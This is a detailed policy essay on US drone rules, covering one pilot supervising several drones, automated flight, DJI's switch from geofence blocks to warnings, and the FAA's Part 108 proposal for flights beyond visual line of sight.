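Companies sell something close to a shared pilot when the customer is buying a result. Wing offers shops drone delivery without extra staff, so a shop with three orders a day in effect shares a pilot with the other shops in the area. Security could work the same way. Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six* reports that Sunflower Labs, which makes automated security drones, received a waiver for one pilot to fly up to six drones and is aiming at commercial, industrial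 and residential sites. Few homes need six security drones, so the ratio helps at residential sites only if one pilot covers several properties.

Having one pilot oversee many drones suits roofers and farmers less well than delivery and security companies, whose drones leave from the same prepared place every day. A roofer works at a new address each time, so somebody would have to check each site for obstacles and a reliable signal. A distant pilot also cannot see the drone, so under Part 107 the service would need a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight as well as one for a single pilot to fly several drones at once.

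Demand is also a problem, since sharing a pilot works best when customers need one at different times. After a hailstorm, roofers across the county want to fly on the same morning, and neighbouring farms wait for the same calm weather to spray. A service with enough pilots for those days would leave some of them idle for the rest of the month. The roofer would still have to keep the neighbours out of the garden, so an untrained person would be doing the part of the job that protects people on the ground.

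### One error, many aircraft

The best argument for having one pilot supervise a fleet is that the pilot can command every drone at once, for example to ground them all after a crash. When two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Arizona, a pilot assigned only to the second might not have heard about the first crash in time. The same control means that one wrong command can affect the whole fleet. A Zipline pilot who meant to bring down a single drone by parachute but selected the whole fleet could cause a dozen unplanned landings, unless the software asked for confirmation.

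An outage is harder to guard against. If a control centre loses its power or network, every drone it supervises can lose its link at the same moment. Each drone has a preset response to a lost link, but software that brings one drone home safely may not cope when 20 head for the same landing pads. The conditions on Wing's 50-drone waiver deal mainly with faults in individual drones. A backup centre would help, and Wing has opened two centres, in California and Texas, but each would need enough pilots on duty to take over the other's flights.

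Some of this risk would remain with one pilot per drone. An error in a software update affects every drone that receives it, however many people are watching. Around Dallas, Flytrex and its competitors also share their drones' positions through a common traffic network, so a fault in that network could affect several companies at once. More pilots would have a chance to notice the problem, but they would all be relying on the same data.

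### A pilot in name only

Critics on both sides can argue that the supervisor of a large fleet is not really a pilot. Unions can say that someone without a joystick, a camera view or time to study any single flight cannot do a pilot's job. Supporters of full automation can agree and conclude that the pilot's certificate is a formality. Critics can cite Wing's own statement that individual flights do not require human interaction.

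The title of pilot does mean less for someone overseeing 100 drones than for someone overseeing four. A police pilot with four drones can send a fresh one to relieve another whose battery is low and still follow what both are doing. Nobody can follow a hundred flights that way. At that scale the pilot mostly decides whether the fleet should be flying at all, which is an important decision but much closer to an airline dispatcher's than to a pilot's.

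The present certificate suits supervising a fleet better than it suits flying by hand. It requires a knowledge test on weather and airspace, both of which a supervisor has to judge. It doesn't require a flight test, which would be of little use to a supervisor. This is a reason to test supervisors' knowledge, but it doesn't show that they need a pilot's certificate, particularly at parcel airlines, where the FAA already approves the training.

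Better evidence would come from counting how often supervisors overrule the software and how often they are right. Companies presumably have these records. The reports that the FAA's fact sheet lists for Part 108 operators include unplanned landings, lost links and damage above $500, but not cases where a supervisor stepped in and prevented such an event.

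## The case for automated flight with a simple interface

A farmer with one drone gains nothing from a rule that lets each pilot oversee twenty. A drone that worked like a washing machine would help more, because the farmer could choose a job, press start and do something else while software flew it.

Supporters of automated flight argue that people buy a simple tool to avoid hiring a specialist, so requiring a skilled pilot removes the reason to buy it. They also argue that people get tired and distracted, so requiring a pilot keeps the least reliable part of the system in control.

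The argument about buying fits American law less well than it seems to. Part 107 does not require flying skill, and its certificate is cheap. The heavier burden is that someone has to keep the drone in sight for the whole flight, so automating it saves the owner little work. Dropping the certificate but keeping the visual line of sight rule would still require a farmer to stand in the field and watch the drone.

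### From hobby drones to docking stations

Consumer drone makers had automated many safety functions by the time regulators began to write rules for them. DJI (2025), the Chinese company that dominates the market, says it was the first to install altitude limits, obstacle sensors and an automatic return when the battery runs low or the link fails. In 2013 it added a geofence, which, according to Fortune (2015), compared the drone's satellite position with a map of no-fly zones and kept the drone out of restricted airspace. DJI was then also working to add temporary restrictions around sports events, after a drone had crashed into the stands at the US Open tennis tournament.

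The FAA's first draft of Part 107, in 2015, included a "micro" class with lighter rules for the smallest drones. Users would still have had to know the subjects on the knowledge test, but they could have declared that they did instead of taking it. They could have flown over bystanders, though only in airspace that air traffic control does not manage. The final rule left the class out.

The industry disagreed about how far to automate flight. Geo Week News' *Rise of the Machines* describes a conference panel from around that time where an audience member asked whether the government might one day allow only autonomous drones, since software can avoid airports and a person "might do something stupid". John Perry, who ran the drone maker Altavian, said no, because a pilot must always be responsible and liable. Don Weigel of Airware, a drone software company, thought more automation was the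 safest course, especially when something on the aircraft breaks.

A representative of DroneDeploy, which makes drone mapping software, went further, arguing that companies could not deliver parcels within hours if every flight needed a pilot's constant involvement. He expected a regulator to require standard hardware that checks satellite reception and the radio link, and blocks takeoff if either fails. But nobody on the panel claimed removing the pilot would make flying safer.

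In 2016 the FAA agreed that autonomous flight "could add significant utility", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Regulatory Turbulence En Route to a Fantastic Future of Autonomous Commercial Drones*, a law firm's commentary. But the agency still required a certified pilot because it had doubts about automatic lookout, which better steering software does not resolve. Later that year a White House report on artificial intelligence noted that the agency had no clear path to a rule for fully autonomous flight, according to Nextgov's *Should Human-Operated and Automated Vehicles Have to Meet the Same Standards?* (2016).

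Skydio, an American company whose drones steer around obstacles by themselves, made the fullest case for automated flight in *Autonomy is the New Opportunity for Part 107 Drone Operators*. It argued that automation makes drones easier and safer to use, and that more people then find uses for them. Its best example was inspecting the underside of a bridge, where satellite signals fail, steel disturbs the compass and there are many things to hit.

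Skydio was responding to a DroneXL article in which Haye Kesteloo warned that "if you are a responsible Part 107 pilot, Skydio is not your friend". DJI, Skydio's main competitor, had shared the article. Skydio replied that certified pilots would gain work, because its partner EagleView planned to hire and train more of them to inspect roofs. So Skydio was asking for the pilot's job to be made easier, and it did not ask the FAA to abolish the role.

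Skydio's evidence that human pilots are the weak part was thin. It pointed to the many crash videos online and said 55% of business users named crashing as their top concern. Neither shows how often people crash compared with software, and only accident records can. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a race that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory held between self-flying drones and a professional pilot. The pilot was faster, but the software flew more or less the same path on every lap. A fence inspection needs that consistency, but the race was on a fixed course with few surprises.

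DJI and Skydio now also sell docking stations, weatherproof boxes where a drone lands and recharges between flights. A user in another town can start a flight. The Part 108 proposal would legally require a version of this arrangement, which it calls simplified user interaction, for long-distance flights.

### After the farmer presses start

Suppose the farmer keeps a drone in a docking station and wants it to check a fence two miles away. (In the United States this would currently take a waiver, because nobody could see the drone.)

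The farmer traces the fence on a satellite photograph in an app. The photograph must line up with the ground and be recent enough to show new obstacles, such as a mast that went up last month. The software also depends on the farmer to know who will be there, because the app won't show that a neighbour has a crew repairing the fence that morning.

Next, the software compares the area with maps of restricted airspace. Near many airports, it can request permission through LAANC, the FAA's automated approval system, and get an answer almost immediately. This step needs an internet connection and accurate maps, and the official maps have gaps. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by ASSURE, an FAA-funded group of universities, describes a hospital in Daytona Beach with two helicopter pads. LAANC could approve drone flights up to 100 feet directly above the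 main pad because the maps behind it did not seem to account for heliports.

An automated check there would have found nothing wrong, and a person might not have done better. The researchers doubted that most drone users would recognise a rooftop helicopter pad from the ground, and they wanted the training to cover it. A certificate could test knowledge of heliports if the FAA added the topic.

Some flight restrictions cannot be mapped. In January 2026 the FAA banned drones within 3,000 feet horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of vehicles belonging to several federal agencies, including the one that runs immigration enforcement. PetaPixel's *FAA Lifts Blanket Aerial Ban It Placed to Protect ICE Activity* (2026) reports complaints from press photographers that the ban covered unmarked and rented vehicles. A photojournalist sued, arguing that nobody could check in advance where the vehicles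 were, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Journalist’s lawsuit prompts FAA to abandon no fly zone near DHS vehicles* (2026). The FAA replaced the ban with a warning in April. Certified pilots could not have complied reliably either, so the episode is a better argument against such rules than against automation.

The services that supply airspace data can also disappear, and a farmer who never learned to read an airspace chart would then have no other way to check the airspace. In January 2026 CHIRP (2026), a confidential incident-reporting programme for British aviation, hoped that Altitude Angel's services could be kept running, because drone pilots and some airports relied on them. A Spanish company then bought the traffic-management system, but CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026), published in June, still described the future of the planning app as unclear.

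The software then plans a route, for which it needs the height of the ground and anything standing on it. Many drones measure height from their takeoff point. If the farmer sets a height of 100 feet and a hill on the route rises 120 feet above the takeoff point, the drone will fly into the hill unless the software uses terrain data, which usually leaves out wires.

Planning also has to account for wind. A drone that cruises at 30 miles per hour covers the two miles to the fence in less than two and a half minutes with a 20-mile-per-hour wind behind it. Against the same wind, the trip home takes twelve minutes. Software that worked out the return from distance alone would allow four minutes, and the drone would run out of battery before it got home. Good software measures the wind during the flight and turns the drone back earlier. It can also prevent takeoff when the wind is too strong, although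 a sensor at the docking station may underestimate the wind higher up.

Steep valleys and tall buildings can weaken the satellite signals a drone uses to hold its position. Cameras that track the ground can take over, but they work poorly in the dark and over water.

Equipment on the drone can also cause problems. In March 2025 a British operator was testing a Velos V3, a drone helicopter weighing up to 25 kilograms, after fitting a transponder to make it visible to other aircraft. The drone crossed its geofence as planned, flew to a preset safe point and started to land. The pilot then ordered it to resume the mission. Shortly afterwards it received false commands, fell and burned. The accident investigators' bulletin, which CHIRP reprinted, concluded that the transponder had probably interfered with the control signals. The bulletin does not attribute the crash to the pilot's decision,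 but a drone without a resume button would probably have been lower when the false commands arrived, and perhaps already on the ground.

To avoid obstacles, the drone needs cameras or other sensors that can detect them in time. Thin objects are the usual problem. One pilot told CHIRP about flying a small DJI drone low along a river gorge, trusting it to stop for branches. It missed a fine branch and got stuck above deep water, and the pilot had to abandon it. CHIRP's reviewers added that such sensors have blind spots and work less well in poor light. Fence inspections almost always involve wires, so the practical solution is to fly above them and accept less detailed images.

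When a drone loses its link or its battery runs low, it flies home at a preset height, which has to clear everything along the way. If a user leaves that height at 100 feet and lives behind a row of 110-foot poplars, the drone will hit the trees, but only during an emergency return.

In most of these cases, the software's best response is to refuse the flight or end it early. Doing so causes little harm when nobody is on board, and the software has an advantage here over a person who has driven an hour to the site and wants to get the job done. This works only for problems that the sensors or the data reveal, so somebody still has to know about the repair crew at the fence.

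### Settings and modes

Without a joystick, users still have to make some decisions. Most drones have several automatic modes and a menu of settings, and a user can choose the wrong mode or forget which one is active. Human factors researchers call this a mode error.

In one of two examples in CHIRP's June 2026 edition, a person used a drone to film a fireworks display at home, then switched off the controller while the drone was still hovering and started chatting to a neighbour. The owner expected the drone to fly home, but about 15 minutes later it came down and seems to have clipped a car. CHIRP's reviewers thought it might have been set to hover if it lost its link, in which case it would have waited until its battery ran down and then landed where it was.

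In the other case, a drone in follow mode, filming its owner from a fixed distance as he or she walked, hit an oncoming cyclist on the helmet. The cyclist was unhurt but thought a hit four inches lower would probably have caused facial injuries. The reviewers said the user should have set the drone to fly above anyone likely to pass and switched on obstacle sensing, if the model had it. They were not sure the sensors would have reacted in time if the drone and cyclist were moving towards each other.

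Two voluntary reports, one from the drone's owner and one from the cyclist, cannot show how common such mistakes are. Flying skill would not have prevented them, because the drones flew as configured and the users had misunderstood the settings.

Trained professionals make the same kind of mistake. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that experienced airline pilots had gaps in their understanding of the autopilot's modes and sometimes lost track of which one was active. Airliners have far more modes than a small drone, so the finding does not apply directly to drones. But if thousands of hours of flying do not prevent these mistakes, the Part 107 written test is unlikely to, since it covers weather and airspace but not the menus of any particular drone.

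Supporters of automated flight with a simple interface reply that manufacturers can prevent these errors through design. They could make controllers that can't be switched off while the drone is in the air, keep obstacle sensing always on in follow mode, and have the software calculate the return height from terrain data instead of having the user set it. This is a good reply to both of CHIRP's cases, because each change removes a choice that somebody got wrong.

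Automating settings works less well where the right choice depends on the job. Hovering after a lost link was a bad setting in a back garden, but it is the right one under a bridge, where a drone climbing to its return height would hit the bridge. Either the software has to detect that the drone is under a bridge or the user has to enter that information. Wrong automatic choices are also harder to notice. A farmer who has never set a return height has no reason to think of it when the phone company puts up a mast.

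### Skill, knowledge and obedience

Simple controls are supposed to let untrained people fly safely. They largely make up for a lack of flying skill, since software already holds a small drone steady and lands it better than a beginner could. They help less with knowledge of the rules, because the software can supply only the rules in its data, and it has even less influence over whether the user wants to obey them.

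Ordinary users can get into trouble because they don't know the rules. Skores (2026) reports in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* that in the summer of 2026 the authorities charged a 26-year-old Texan with flying too close to a World Cup event in Houston. He had allegedly been trying to film a church. It is not clear whether he knew about the restriction, but someone who buys an easy-to-fly drone for that kind of filming may never have heard of temporary flight restrictions. An app with current data can prevent such mistakes better than a certificate can, because even a certified pilot has to remember to check for restrictions.

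The ASSURE researchers also found a drone flight in Terre Haute, Indiana, that took off from a fast-food restaurant, crossed a federal prison and then flew over the county jail. They could not check whether the flight had permission, so they could only call it suspect. If the pilot was smuggling contraband, as one would guess, they already had the skill and knowledge they needed, and a simple interface would have made the job easier.

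The same study gives a rough idea of how often people fly above 400 feet, which is generally the limit under Part 107. Of 6,037 flights, 573 reached between 400 and 500 feet and 781 reached 500 feet or more, according to Embry-Riddle, the aeronautical university that led the study. Some of these flights may have had permission. Judging by the types of drone, the researchers thought the flights above 500 feet were probably recreational, which would mean that many of the people breaking the limit had never needed the Part 107 certificate.

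This is some evidence against the idea that easy-to-fly drones make untrained users safe, since recreational models are among the easiest to fly. It is weaker evidence that certificates work, because people who fly for a living may follow the rules to protect their business.

### What DJI's geofence prevented

A manufacturer can try to make up for pilots who don't know or don't follow airspace rules by building a drone that will not enter forbidden airspace. DJI did this for more than a decade and then largely stopped. Its choices matter because its drones made more than 96% of the US flights that ASSURE's researchers detected, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*.

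The clearest finding about geofences comes from a small study near the Daytona Beach airport, where Embry-Riddle researchers tracked 192 flights by 73 DJI drones over 13 days in May 2018. Geofence zones that only displayed a warning, or that the user could easily override, did little to keep people out, while zones that restricted the drone worked better. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* reports that one drone flew within a quarter of a nautical mile of a runway's approach path, at a height through which a landing aircraft had probably just descended. According to AOPA, lead author Ryan Wallace acknowledged that the sample was small and that he could not tell whether the people flying near runways knew the danger.

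ASSURE's larger study collected data between November 2023 and November 2024, while DJI still blocked flights in its restricted zones. The researchers used receivers that pick up Remote ID, a broadcast that works like a licence plate for drones. They compared the flights with the FAA's maps of the area around three airports, which give the maximum height for automatic approval in each square.

| Airport | Flights detected | No matching automated approval | Flights above the mapped height |
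|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 47% | 48% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 68% | 26% |
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 81% | Most position reports (72%) |

Some of these users may have had another kind of permission from the FAA, so the table is not a count of violations. The receivers also missed any drone that was not broadcasting, and in April 2025 only about half of the drones registered for commercial use had the equipment to broadcast. Still, a lot of people seem to have flown where or how they should not have while the geofence was in force. Many probably never encountered it, because DJI drew its airport zones from an international standard that did not always match the FAA's maps, so a drone could break an FAA limit without reaching a DJI boundary.

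The pattern is similar at stadiums. The National Football League recorded about a dozen drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in 2017 and more than 2,800 in its 2023 season, according to CSIS. Dedrone, a drone-detection company, counted over 12,600 violations of no-fly zones around events in 2024, 8% more than the year before, according to Commercial UAV News. These figures show that geofences left a large problem unsolved, though the rise doesn't prove they were useless, because more people owned drones by then and more detectors were in use.

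On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its American no-fly zones into warning zones. The app now alerts users but lets them keep flying. The company had already made the same change in several European countries.

DJI gave practical reasons for no longer blocking flights over airports. A pilot could get instant FAA approval to fly near an airport but still have to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the drone, which was a serious problem for emergency services. DJI also said that regulators hold the operator responsible and had never made geofencing compulsory. The FAA confirmed in a statement to Hunterbrook that it still did not require geofencing (*CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS*).

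Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, publicly disagreed. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him as saying there was substantial evidence that geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". The change looked worse because, only days earlier, a small DJI drone had damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of service for a while. But that collision happened under the old system, so it is also an example of the geofence failing.

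An article in Commercial UAV News describes a case in which the geofence worked. Security staff noticed somebody repeatedly switching a drone and its controller off and on inside restricted airspace, apparently puzzled that the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find the person and explain the rules before the drone took off. The story comes from people who sell counter-drone systems, but it is plausible. It shows that a block helps most with people who don't know the rule, since a smuggler would buy a drone without the block or modify one to remove it.

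ASSURE's researchers predicted that removing the limits would probably lead to more incursions near airports and other protected places. It is still unclear whether it has. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives almost the same number of reports of drones near American airports for the second quarter of 2026 (601) as for a year earlier (617), but both quarters came after the change, so they cannot show its effect. The article also gives 382 reports for the last quarter of 2019 and 304 for the last quarter of 2025, which does not look like a surge.

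These sighting reports are poor evidence either way. The crew of a JetBlue flight reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near New York in June 2026, but an inspection found no damage.

A newer ASSURE study found that 58% of flights in the mapped areas exceeded the height limits, and DroneXL (2026) blamed the loss of geofencing. The figure is worrying, but the explanation is doubtful, because the share near Daytona Beach was already 48% under the old system and the newer study covers different places. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* describes its results as preliminary and mentions problems with data quality. DJI said the European change brought "no evidence of increased risk" but gave no figures.

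A block that users cannot easily dismiss probably keeps out more people who do not know the rules than a warning does. To avoid the delay a block can cause, the 2018 researchers proposed that a drone near an airport stay locked until the FAA's system approved the flight, then unlock automatically. That would suit the farmer, who would never have to read a chart. A rescue crew in a valley with no phone signal would still need some way to override the lock.

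## What the rules require, and what the United States has proposed

The FAA (2025) published its Part 108 proposal on 7 August 2025 to create a "predictable and clear pathway" for low-altitude flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), including parcel delivery, crop spraying and surveying. Under the proposal, a farmer who wants to check a fence two miles away would apply for a permit instead of a waiver, and nobody on the farm would need a remote pilot certificate.

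The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load, about as much as a small two-seat aeroplane. They could fly no higher than 400 feet and could not carry people. Companies would launch them from designated places closed to the public, and the FAA would approve the area where each company flies. Unlike most drones under Part 107, they could pass over bystanders, though not over concerts, sports crowds or packed parks.

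Part 107 would remain in force for flights within sight, so a surveyor photographing a suburban roof would notice little change. But the FAA would stop granting Part 107 waivers for BVLOS flights and move all paid delivery out of that rule, according to DroneXL's (2025) review of the 647-page draft. Most businesses that fly drones long distances would then have to use Part 108.

### Person, certificate, ratio and controls

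The proposal changes all four of the requirements behind the phrase "require a pilot".

| Requirement | Part 107 | Part 108 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Person assigned to the flight | Always a remote pilot in command | A flight coordinator, if the manufacturer's instructions call for one |
| Certificate | Remote pilot certificate, earned by a knowledge test | None |
| Drones per person | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver | Set by the manufacturer and reviewed by the FAA |
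| Hand controls | Allowed, but not generally required | Prohibited |

Almost every company would need an operations supervisor, but DroneXL points out that a company would need a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required one. If the FAA accepted a manufacturer's case that its drone needed no coordinator, the drone could fly with nobody watching.

The FAA's fact sheet gives a different impression. It lists the flight coordinator as one of two required positions and describes coordinators stepping in when a flight becomes unsafe. The fact sheet is a short summary, so the detailed draft is the better guide. Companies would still have to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight, so the records might name someone for a flight that nobody had watched.

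The company would decide whether its own staff were qualified, and they would not need a certificate. A coordinator would need five hours of experience on the same make and model within the past year, overseen by someone the company considers qualified. The supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise, as judged by the company. Neither would need a medical certificate, but nobody could serve with a known condition that would interfere with safe flying. Part 107 has a similar rule for pilots now.

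The FAA proposed some protections that Part 107 lacks. Staff could work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours' rest before each shift and one day off a week. The Transportation Security Administration would vet them and could check their fingerprints against criminal records. However, the government might not test whether flight coordinators understood airspace maps.

In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette criticises the standard that would replace the test. The draft would require supervisors and coordinators to be "familiar" with airspace and flight restrictions, but it does not define how anyone would prove it. Duquette, formerly a licensed airline dispatcher, would define the word as completing an FAA-accredited course every 12 months and would add a certificate modelled on the dispatcher's. A regulator could require the course without the certificate. A yearly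 course would probably do more for a coordinator's knowledge than an exam passed once, and it would leave the company free to choose its staff.

The proposal sets no general limit on the number of drones per person. The manufacturer would state in its instructions how many drones of that model one coordinator may supervise, and the FAA would consider plans to fly several at once case by case. Manufacturers know better than anyone how often their drones need human help. They also have a commercial reason to state a high number, because drones are cheaper to run when each coordinator supervises more of them. Wing and Zipline design the drones they fly, so each would in effect propose the workload of its own employees, and the FAA's review would be the only outside check.

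Professional drone pilots argued most about the fourth change. Proposed section 108.810 would require a drone to be stable and controllable by its own software "without manual flight control being necessary or available". Under simplified user interaction, a coordinator could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen to tell the drone to change speed, height or heading, but the FAA would not accept a stick, throttle or hand controller with joysticks.

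A coordinator who saw a crane ahead could order a new heading or tell the drone to climb, but could not ease it down between two trees by hand. The line between commanding and steering is a little blurred, since somebody who taps "left ten degrees" every two seconds is more or less steering. Even then, the software keeps the drone steady between taps and could reject a command that would fly it into a wall.

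### The FAA's reasons

The FAA gives its reasons in the preamble to the proposed rule. It argues that the pilot of a crewed aircraft keeps the flight safe from the cockpit, but a drone has nobody on board, so the industry has come to depend on technology instead. As the technology improves, the FAA says, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". By this reasoning, if software does the pilot's job, a pilot's certificate no longer fits the work, and responsibility should move to the organisation that chooses, maintains and supervises the software.

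The preamble also explains why Part 107 pilots would still have to take a knowledge test. The FAA says most of them are hobbyists and individuals who are less likely to know the rules, and that their drones "rely heavily on user input and hand flying", so a test is a sensible check. Under Part 108, the FAA would focus on the company and the aircraft instead.

That account of Part 107 is odd because most hobbyists fly under a separate law. People who fly under Part 107 also depend less on hand-flying than the preamble suggests, since the surveyor's software flies nearly all of the roof inspection. The Part 107 test has never measured hand-flying, so the amount of hand-flying can't explain who should take it.

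The FAA's proposed Part 108 would shift some responsibility for safety from the pilot to companies. Under the current Part 107, the FAA does not inspect most drones and relies on the pilot to make up for any faults in them. Under Part 108, the manufacturer would have to declare that the drone met industry standards, build in backups for its power and propulsion, and give the FAA access to its facilities and data. Companies approved to provide automated data services would help drones avoid each other, partly by comparing planned routes before takeoff. If all of this works, the flight coordinator, who would oversee the automated flight, would have fewer chances to make a mistake and fewer mistakes by others to correct.

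Whether it works depends on how reliable the drones are, and the proposed flight test would be weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A design would have to fly for 150 hours without a failure that led to an unsafe condition. A drone that had such failures at random, once every 150 hours on average, would still have about a 37% chance of passing. The chance would fall to 5% only if the drone failed about every 50 hours. A company flying 25 drones for six hours each a day would log 150 flight hours daily, so if each drone averaged one dangerous failure every 150 hours, the company could expect one a day.

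The test would therefore catch bad designs without showing that the ones that passed were good. The backups and industry standards might provide that assurance, and manufacturers would have to collect data once their drones were in service. But the FAA's case for removing the pilot depends on the aircraft being reliable, and 150 hours of testing seems short for a delivery drone that would spend its working life flying over houses.

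### Permits and certificates

Part 108 would drop the certificate that individuals hold. Companies would need an operating certificate for riskier work, but most would need only a permit.

A permit would last two years and cover one type of work, with limits on the fleet, the weight of each drone and the number of people living below. The FAA would sort land into five categories by population density, with Category 5 the most crowded.

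| Work under a permit | Fleet limit | Heaviest drone | Most crowded category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivery | 100 | 55 pounds | 3 |
| Agriculture, including spraying | 10 | 1,320 pounds | 1 |
| Surveying and inspection | Fewer than 25 | 110 pounds | 3 |
| Public-interest work under government contract | Fewer than 25 | 110 pounds | 3, or any if lives are in immediate danger |
| Staff training | Fewer than 10 | 1,320 pounds | 1 |
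| Demonstrations and air shows | Fewer than 50 | 110 pounds | 2 |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 pounds | 3 |

The fleet limits apply to the company, so they do not determine how many drones one coordinator may watch. They also are not especially small. Under a permit, a delivery company with 100 drones, each making four flights an hour for twelve hours, could complete 4,800 flights a day. The 130,000 daily flights Zipline wanted in Arizona would need an operating certificate.

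A company with an operating certificate would have no fleet limit. Its delivery drones could weigh up to 110 pounds and its survey drones up to 1,320, although drones above 110 pounds could not fly over the most crowded category of area. The company would have to run a formal training programme, assess the risk to people on the ground and to its radio links, and set up a safety management system, a standing procedure for finding hazards and dealing with them before they cause an accident. The FAA would review all this closely before issuing the certificate and would supervise the company more afterwards.

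This arrangement puts most of the scrutiny on the largest companies, which are also best able to train staff without being told to. If company responsibility replaces the pilot's certificate, it is most likely to fail at small permit holders, which would not have to show the FAA their training programmes.

Small companies nevertheless complained that the proposal was too demanding. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's digest of the public comments, reports that many commenters saw it as a rule for large, well-funded businesses. A coalition that included the Drone Service Providers Alliance argued that requiring FAA approval for every area of operations "effectively becomes another waiver system". Others objected to using population density as the main measure of risk. At a fenced construction site in a city centre, the only people under the drone may be workers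 who know about it, yet the permit would treat the site like the streets around it.

Checking a fence with one drone would count as surveying, so the farmer would need a permit, an approved area, an operations supervisor, a security check, a launch site closed to the public, and written policies on physical and computer security. The farmer could presumably serve as supervisor, but would still have to write the policies. Someone flying a similar drone over similar land for fun would not need a supervisor, a computer security policy or five hours of experience.

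The proposal would remove the cheapest obstacle, the knowledge test, but it would not make drones as simple to use as washing machines for everyone. The owner of a single drone would still face paperwork that a delivery company can spread over a hundred drones.

### Taking over by hand

Many working pilots objected that section 108.810 takes away their last means of saving a flight. Vic Moss, who runs the Drone Service Providers Alliance, told Commercial UAV News that if something goes wrong, "I want to be able to take over the drone". Drone U wrote that restricting manual control "contradicts safety fundamentals". DLA Piper found that industry groups and individual operators made the same complaint.

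None of these commenters counted how often a pilot had saved a BVLOS flight by hand, so their argument rests on experience and instinct. Like the Pilot Institute's case for hand-flying, it is most convincing for short-range flights.

Moss also gave an example that doesn't involve an emergency. Under a waiver, he can follow moving construction equipment with a drone 3,000 feet away. Nobody can map that route beforehand, because it depends on where the digger goes next. A drone that follows a chosen vehicle by itself might do the job, but filming well means choosing the angle from one moment to the next, which is hard to do by typing in headings. The pilot needs a joystick for this kind of work, so the ban would end it without necessarily making anything safer.

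Operators also say that the ban would ground fleets that fly safely now. Kenji Sugahara, director of the Oregon Department of Aviation, said on a panel reported by Zoldi in *Drone Policy Update* that a drone with manual control would not be eligible under Part 108, so ordinary Part 107 pilots would "have to buy completely new platforms". At the end of September 2025, the FAA's website listed 665 waivers of the visual-line-of-sight rule, according to Furchtgott-Roth, a Heritage Foundation analyst who otherwise welcomed the proposal. The draft gives waiver holders no clear route to Part 108. Industry groups asked the FAA to recognise a good safety record under a waiver.

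The FAA would also accept only drones made in the United States or in a country that has an airworthiness agreement with the United States covering drones, and DLA Piper says no such agreement exists. That rule alone would exclude DJI's drones. A typical four-rotor drone would also struggle to meet the requirement for backup propulsion, because it usually can't stay under control after losing a motor. Most small operators would therefore need new drones even if the FAA deleted the manual-control ban. The ban matters more for the drones they would buy next, since nobody could sell them a model for Part 108 that a person can fly by hand.

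Furchtgott-Roth also makes a legal argument. The Heritage Foundation published the comment, but Furchtgott-Roth signed it in a personal capacity. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to write "standards for remote pilots or UAS operators" for BVLOS flights, taking account of "varying levels of automated control". UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems. Furchtgott-Roth argues that Congress must have expected some of these drones to have pilots, and that a rule open only to highly automated drones replaces Congress's decision with the agency's. Furchtgott-Roth adds that Congress defined a drone as an aircraft that nobody on board can control, which still allows control from the ground.

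The word "or" weakens the first half of this argument. Congress asked for standards for pilots or operators, and the FAA can reply that it has written many standards for operators. The phrase about varying levels of automation helps Furchtgott-Roth more, because it is hard to take account of several levels in a rule that allows only the highest. I am not sure how a court would read it, but the FAA could more easily defend a rule that left some route open for piloted drones.

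Furchtgott-Roth approves of the FAA's lighter staff requirements and does not want the pilot's certificate back, arguing that licensing does not improve safety by itself. The comment would let the FAA decide what, if anything, to require of remote pilots. Taken to its limit, that position would let an untrained employee fly a heavy drone by hand far out of sight. The unions and training schools want both hand controls and a certificate, which is easier to defend.

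The FAA has not yet answered these comments. Federal law requires it to give reasoned responses to significant objections when it issues the final rule. So far its only explanation is in the preamble, where the argument about automation supports half of section 108.810. If software can fly the drone safely, manual control may not be necessary, but that is not a reason to make it unavailable.

There is a reasonable argument for banning coordinators from having a joystick, though the passages quoted from the preamble do not spell it out. Somebody who has never practised hand-flying may panic, grab the joystick and turn a safe automatic landing into a crash. Since the FAA would not test coordinators' flying, it has good reason not to let them have one. The ban therefore follows from dropping the pilot. But this argument gives no reason to deny a joystick to somebody who has practised and can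 prove it. The FAA could allow for such people by deleting the words "or available" and requiring a flight test for anyone who uses the controls.

### Who would still need the test

Under the proposal, a surveyor who flies a two-pound drone over one roof and watches it the whole time would still have to pass the Part 107 test, but a flight coordinator watching several 55-pound delivery drones over a suburb would not. A 55-pound drone falling from 100 feet carries up to 5,500 foot-pounds of energy, hundreds of times the FAA's injury limit for small drones flying over people under Part 107.

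The FAA would examine the delivery company's drones, procedures and flying area, but it examines almost nothing about the surveyor's. Requiring the test only for the surveyor therefore makes sense if the delivery company checks what the test used to cover.

The preamble's distinction between individuals, who need a test, and organisations, which do not, fails for a company of one. A farmer with a permit is the operator, the supervisor and probably the coordinator, with no employer to provide the training. The farmer would need the certificate to fly a drone within sight under Part 107, but not to send one two miles away under Part 108.

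DroneXL notes that the draft would also give people who already hold the certificate no credit towards the Part 108 training, although many of the subjects are the same, so each company would decide whether to recognise the certificate. The simplest fix would be to ask coordinators at permit-holding companies to pass the existing knowledge test. The agency might reply that this would bring back a pilot's certificate for people who are not pilots, but it could give the qualification a different name.

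### Where the rule stands

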